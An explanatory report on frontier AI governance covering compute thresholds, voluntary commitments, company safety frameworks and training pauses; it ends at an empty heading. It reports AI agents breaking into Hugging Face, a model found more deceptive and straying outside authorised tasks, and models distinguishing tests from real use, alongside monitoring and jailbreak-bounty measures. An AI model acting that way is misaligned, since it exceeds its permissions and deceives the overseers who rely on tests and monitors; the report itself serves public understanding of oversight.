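# AI governance since 2020: what governments and companies have adopted, and how far it controls frontier development

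## Frontier development and the ways to govern it

AI governance covers the laws, official powers, company policies and public promises that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A newer part deals with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can draft contracts, write programs, look for security flaws and answer questions about virology, so nobody can list its uses in advance. Governments have therefore looked for ways to regulate the model itself or the company that trains it, called a frontier developer.

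In 2020, a frontier AI company decided alone which models to train, how to use them and when to release them, subject only to the laws that apply to any business. Governments and companies have since added commitments, tests, disclosure laws and, in a few cases, prohibitions. These measures vary greatly in how much they take those decisions away from the company.

Few companies can afford to compete at this level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its median estimates of their computing power at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent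 of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to about 0.6 million at SpaceXAI, but the error ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which governments can also regulate. All five developers belong to American companies, but a separate Epoch AI count of very large models includes some from ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Huawei in China and from Mistral in France.

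### Where a rule can act

The *International AI Safety Report* divides the development of a general-purpose system into six steps, from collecting data to updating a product that customers already use. Four stages are enough to describe where rules apply: training, internal use, release, and the period after release.

During training, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a model while a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The longest phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

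A rule that applies before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it has to rely on little information. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what a developer knows at each point before training. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer has design concepts and an upper bound on the chips available. In the last two weeks, it has a final configuration and committed hardware, and can state the size of the run with confidence, but nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

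Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using a working model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often run versions without the safeguards that customers get, including "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. They may also let the model do things it cannot do for any customer, such as change experimental code or launch new training runs. Internal use is now a large part of how the companies operate. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

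A public release produces user reports, press coverage and independent research, but outsiders see almost nothing of internal use except what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies that build them, and found that governance of that stage appeared to be absent. Some later laws cover internal use, at least on paper. Internal use matters even for public products, because a model used inside the company may be helping to build the next one.

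Release means offering the model to people outside the company. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Product law has traditionally applied from release, and most outside testing happens shortly before it. Release is also close to the last point at which banning an open-weight model would have much effect, because nobody can recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted model.

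After release, a developer that has kept the weights private can still watch for misuse, correct faults, cut off customers or withdraw the model. Rules for this stage include duties to report serious incidents and orders to take a model down. These rules are needed because tests before release can miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It also says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use.

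### Measuring a model by its training compute

A law aimed at frontier models needs some way of picking them out, and the commonest one is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P includes only the active ones.

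Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That puts it just above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act and far below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws. A developer can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the running time. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. With a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the same cluster would train the 200-billion-parameter example in about three weeks.

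The approximation comes close to a detailed calculation. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from the detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept either the formula or the hardware count, within an error margin of 30%. For the worked example, that margin runs from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model's actual compute could be on either side of the threshold.

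Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission includes compute used for fine-tuning and for most privately generated training data. It excludes failed experiments and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation). These exclusions can be large. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The legal figure therefore covers one model and is a poor measure of the whole effort behind it.

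Erben and colleagues give four practical reasons why lawmakers chose compute as the basis for thresholds. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training it, and they know the amount before release. Outsiders, including cloud providers, can in principle check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Finally, because compute is expensive, a threshold applies to the richest companies and exempts small ones.

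Training compute has become a less reliable measure of capability because training methods keep improving, so a given ability needs less compute each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. The wide range shows how hard the reduction is to measure, but even at the lowest estimate, a fixed threshold would soon miss capable models.

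Developers have also found gains outside the main training run. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes recent improvements increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through a problem in many steps before answering. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds exclude this computation. He suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, though their direction is consistent with what developers have been doing.

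A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, including some that are no longer remarkable, because training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Many of these figures are rough because developers often publish too little for a direct calculation. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would place the worked example anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

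Erben and colleagues propose raising the European compute threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which officials would then examine by other means. Ansari also considers compute useful as a first screen but insufficient on its own. This seems right, because compute is a good guide to which companies a regulator should look at but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

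In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on development based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers perplexity per token and makes a direct comparison of the two companies' models misleading.

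### From principles to proposals

In 2020, no government had a rule aimed at frontier models, and there were only statements of ethical principle. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted principles in 2019 that called for AI to be fair, transparent, robust and accountable, but they gave officials no power over companies. The models were also much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-3, among the largest of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP under the formula, a thirtieth of the later EU threshold.

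The European Union was preparing its AI Act at the time. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers first built the Act around AI systems as used in particular contexts and held the provider of each system responsible. They added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT and similar products appeared during the negotiations.

By 2023 proposals for governing the models directly had multiplied. The main ones are these:

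- Reporting would oblige developers to tell a government about large training runs, test results or serious incidents.
- Outside testing would let independent experts or a public institute examine a model, preferably before release.
- Licensing would require a permit to train or release a model above some level.
- Liability would make developers pay for harm that their models cause, leaving courts to apply the pressure afterwards.
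- Compute limits would cap the computation allowed in a single training run.
- A pause would stop the training of more capable models until developers met agreed safety conditions.
- An international body would set common rules or check compliance across borders, since one country's limit does not bind developers elsewhere.

Licensing had support within the industry as well as among its critics. OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Proposals that differ in strictness also rely on the same tool, a compute threshold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites schemes that would monitor training above a threshold, ban it or require it to be reported. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses compute thresholds to trigger a pause.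 How strict a law is therefore depends largely on what happens to a developer who crosses its threshold.

### Four questions and three degrees of control

Four questions help to establish what a given measure changes:

1. Is it binding?
2. At which stage of development does it act?
3. Can anyone outside the company say no?
4. Has anyone used that power?

A statute binds a company more firmly than a voluntary commitment, which the company can rewrite or abandon, but the statute may require only a published document. The stage at which a rule applies also matters, because a rule that starts at release leaves the company free to train a model and use it internally for months. A power that officials have used is much firmer evidence of control than one they haven't. An unused power may still influence a company that expects a refusal, but outsiders can rarely observe that.

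Outside control over developers comes in degrees. In the weakest form, an authority learns what a developer is training, what its tests found or what went wrong, but the developer still decides what to do. The information may also be limited. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws call for confidential summaries of risk from internal use, without the underlying evaluation data. Even so, officials who know nothing about a model can hardly use any stronger power well.

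Setting conditions goes further, because the developer may proceed only if it carries out certain tests, secures the weights or reduces a particular risk. How far a condition constrains the developer depends largely on who writes it and who judges whether it has been met. If the developer does both, outsiders gain little more than a description of its plans.

Forbidding means that someone outside the company can stop a training run, an internal use or a release, or order a released model withdrawn, even if the company objects. This power can come from a law that wasn't written for AI. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

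## Promises companies made to governments

The first measures that governments aimed at frontier developers were voluntary commitments, which are public promises that are not themselves legally binding. Officials and executives agree on a text without a legislative vote, and the government publishes it with the names of the companies that accept it. The companies often repeat it on their own websites. A company that objects to a clause can try to negotiate it out or decline to sign, and the text sets no penalty for companies that later break their promises.

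### What can hold a company to a promise

Concern for reputation pushes companies to keep their promises when outsiders can see what they have done. Researchers and watchdog groups publicly grade the signatories, and a bad grade may embarrass a company in front of customers, staff and legislators. This pressure is weak for promises about work that outsiders can't see, such as how a company guards its model weights.

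Procurement could give governments more leverage, since they could buy only from companies that keep their promises. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 2023) mentioned forthcoming guidance on how federal agencies buy AI. But neither the White House commitments nor those made in Seoul a year later make any contract depend on compliance.

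Companies can be held to these promises mainly through consumer-protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business conduct under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the states have similar laws. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* argued that this power covers the White House commitments. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Loose wording doesn't necessarily protect a company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. However, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, and a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

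The FTC still claims authority over AI companies. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that gives AI products no exemption from Section 5 of the FTC Act (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). The proposal targets companies that steer their systems' outputs in ways consumers wouldn't expect, which is a different problem from skipping a safety test. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) connects the commission's approach to a federal goal of limiting enforcement theories that may impede AI innovation.

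On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint's opening allegations concern OpenAI's own assurances rather than its promises to governments, but the same argument could apply to those promises.

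### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The full text contains eight commitments, three of which bear most directly on frontier development (White House, 2023).

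The companies promised internal and external red-teaming of every major public release the text covers. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The listed risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment and a model's capacity to copy itself.

The companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which meant storing them in a secure environment, limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs and running a programme to detect insider threats.

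The promise on information sharing is less firm. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but the only definite step they promised was to establish or join a forum for this.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version let anyone outside the company stop a release, and a company could test a model, find a danger and release the model anyway without breaking the testing promise. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the July commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing.

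### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, with 11 actions including risk assessment and incident reporting. Governments wrote the code, and companies did not sign it individually as they had the White House commitments.

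Companies can report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima AI code of conduct through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025. They answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, participants must report at least every 12 months and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD lists the participants but does not endorse or certify them, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes.

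The first round brought in 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but so did telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). The total therefore overstates how many frontier developers reported. The common format makes gaps in the answers easier to spot, but nobody has to act on what the reports contain.

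### Seoul and New Delhi

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to more demanding commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on severe risks, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025.

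The Seoul text covers more of the development process than the White House text. Companies promise to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, if they cannot "keep risks below the thresholds", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

On paper, this is a promise to stop both training and release. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from governments and others it trusts, and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it. The text gives governments no power to intervene if they disagree. Companies may also change their approach, provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

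Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms signed two pledges at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised findings on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Neither pledge would prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Asia Group, in *The Big Picture*, expects the signatories to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. DGA Group judged in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that safety was not a core theme of the summit.

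### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme. They searched each of the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found public evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

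The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the top three each got two of the three possible points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The company scores they describe fit the lower figure.

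On information sharing, every company got a point for joining a forum because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given the UK's institute the pre-release access they had agreed to in November 2023.

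These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so they can understate what companies did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. Other scores are too high. The average for watermarking AI-generated images and audio was 92.2%, partly because companies with no models that generate either passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%.

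It is also hard to tell how much the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to what they promised. That seems plausible to me for testing and public reporting, because the leading developers had commercial reasons to do both anyway.

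The Seoul promise is easier to check, because it required companies to publish a framework by a deadline. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists the date of every public version. By February 11, 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, nine of the 16 original signatories had published a framework and xAI had published a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before Seoul, so the promise required little new from them. But five of the nine (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere) published between February 3 and February 11, which is fairly good evidence that the deadline prompted them to publish.

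The six that missed it were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined the commitments later, bringing the total to 20. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts published frameworks from 12 of them. METR treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases: IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Zhu's collection, from September 2026, covers the same 12 developers and has no framework from any of the six.

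Publishing a document did not always satisfy the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague wording often makes it unclear whether a company has kept a commitment.

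Zhu's study is relevant to another promise in the Seoul text, to explain changes. He traced 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers and compared what had changed with what each company announced. Eight revisions came with some explanation, but a reader could not fully identify 64% of their material changes from it. If a general mention of the type of commitment affected counts as enough, the figure is 30%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to announce a weakening clearly than a strengthening. xAI gave no explanation for any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise. Language models did much of the classification and all of the reliability checks, and their classifications differed most on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in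 part. The 64% figure is therefore less certain than it looks, though the finding about weakening held up when other models repeated the classification on a sample.

### Did the promises delay law or shape it?

Critics worry that a signed commitment reduces the pressure to legislate and gives companies credit for acting responsibly even if they change nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also questions the legitimacy of the White House commitments, arguing that officials and executives negotiated them without public deliberation and that the companies alone then define safety, judge their own performance and revise their promises.

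There is only thin evidence that the promises delayed binding rules. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In the United States, the White House had called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed some mandatory requirements. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, while the commitments stayed in place, but the change of president explains this better than the commitments do.

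There is stronger evidence that the promises shaped later law, because anyone can compare the texts. At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework and explain changes to it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to a framework, with a changelog for each update. Legislators could build on frameworks that most leading developers already had, which probably made the requirement harder to oppose as unworkable.

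The laws also share a weakness with the promises, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing each commitment it has loosened. In the three revisions Zhu examined from before California's law took effect, readers could not fully identify 60% of the material changes from the company's account, compared with 67% in the five revisions from after. Eight revisions are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the legal duty has made companies more forthcoming.

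## Companies' own safety frameworks

Companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework could decide what to put in it. Most said that if tests suggest a model has a certain dangerous ability, they will add certain protections before going further. For example, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the first model for which the company's framework called for stronger safeguards.

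### One model, step by step

Anthropic first identified the danger that a model could help someone with chemical, biological or similar weapons, then set a capability threshold for it. The company's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps nearly the same threshold. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

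Evaluators typically test a model on laboratory problems and compare the plans novices write with its help to the plans they write with only the internet. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well short of the threshold, so an unclear result was enough to require them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

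Anthropic therefore applied safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate models called classifiers screen questions and answers and block material about weapons, though vetted users can get exemptions. The company pays bounties to outsiders who find "jailbreaks", or ways to get a model past its restrictions. It also tightened the security around the model's weights. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, had the final say on the release.

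This is probably the best evidence that a framework can bind the company that wrote it, since releasing Opus 4 without the extra work would have been cheaper. But Anthropic had loosened the ASL-3 security standard eight days earlier, on May 14, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, the standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main danger was large numbers of people using a jailbroken model. That reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to make the change.

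### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could open up new routes and also needs safeguards during development.

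The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before the public launch. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
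| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Internal use | Risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | Covered, including the risk that a model acts against its developer | Covered for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research ability |
| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting a separate trust | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee | The company |
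| If a rival releases without safeguards | Anthropic may go ahead, but must publish its reasoning | OpenAI may lower its requirements, but must say so publicly | Some protections are only recommendations for the whole industry |

None of these texts gives a government or an outside auditor a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in choosing the company's board, has some of the power an outsider would need. It approves the choice of external reviewers and can demand a review. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other companies already impose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The safety committee on the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit can halt a release under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat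 on the company's board at that time.

The frameworks protect less against risks from internal use of a model than from its release. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, so staff may already have used it for weeks before the analysis appears. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but points out that the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance, which makes them hard to treat as a commitment.

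Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated research. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop the company from going ahead.

That threshold has been difficult to define. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and get 3 times as much out of each unit, the combined gain is 9-fold a year. Two years' progress in one would then be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold, far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity would be likely to produce.

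In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold for outside review is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't fit that description. But the change also means AI could take over much of the research without triggering the review.

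In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine the acceleration of its AI R&D. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

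### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, contained the strongest commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The October 2024 revision kept this promise but replaced several fixed requirements with more general ones. Anthropic admitted then that it had not fully followed the first policy in a few cases. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, which the revision extended to six months.

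In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the unconditional promise and separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security that could stop well-resourced attackers. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard it designed for a lesser threat.

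Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI worried that rivals would follow by weakening their own frameworks.

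A narrower duty to delay survives in an appendix. It applies only to models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their protections before going ahead.

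Both duties no longer apply if even one careless competitor has a comparable model. Neither duty covers a model that helps with biological weapons but falls short of the research threshold. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

OpenAI has also loosened its commitments. It had said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate protections, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must still halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, mentioned pausing development if protections were not ready,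 but offered further testing as an alternative.

### Releases that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability had leapt. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* later judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

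Anthropic held the model back by its own judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, because the policy has no threshold for hacking. The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, though it does little to show that the framework caused the decision.

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had similarly dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The tracked categories in OpenAI's published framework concern a model's capabilities rather than behavioural faults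 like these. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic reported more delays in a November 30 essay by Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The internal limit is unusual because it restricted Anthropic's own staff at a stage when outsiders would normally have known nothing about the model.

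### Pauses in training

Some companies have also interrupted training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Its reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

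OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. It then allowed some training and testing of Astra to continue in more secure computing environments, while a significant number of other jobs waited. It also required monitoring whenever the model used tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These are serious measures, but the company chose them during the crisis and said it would revise the framework afterwards.

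Another pause seems to have come soon after. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that the company stopped training and evaluating its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He said that no incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models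 to safety and security work. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

OpenAI has paused frontier training runs for weeks at a time for safety reasons. No developer has publicly reported abandoning such a run for good. The companies chose when to stop and resume, and outsiders know about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them.

### How outsiders rate the companies

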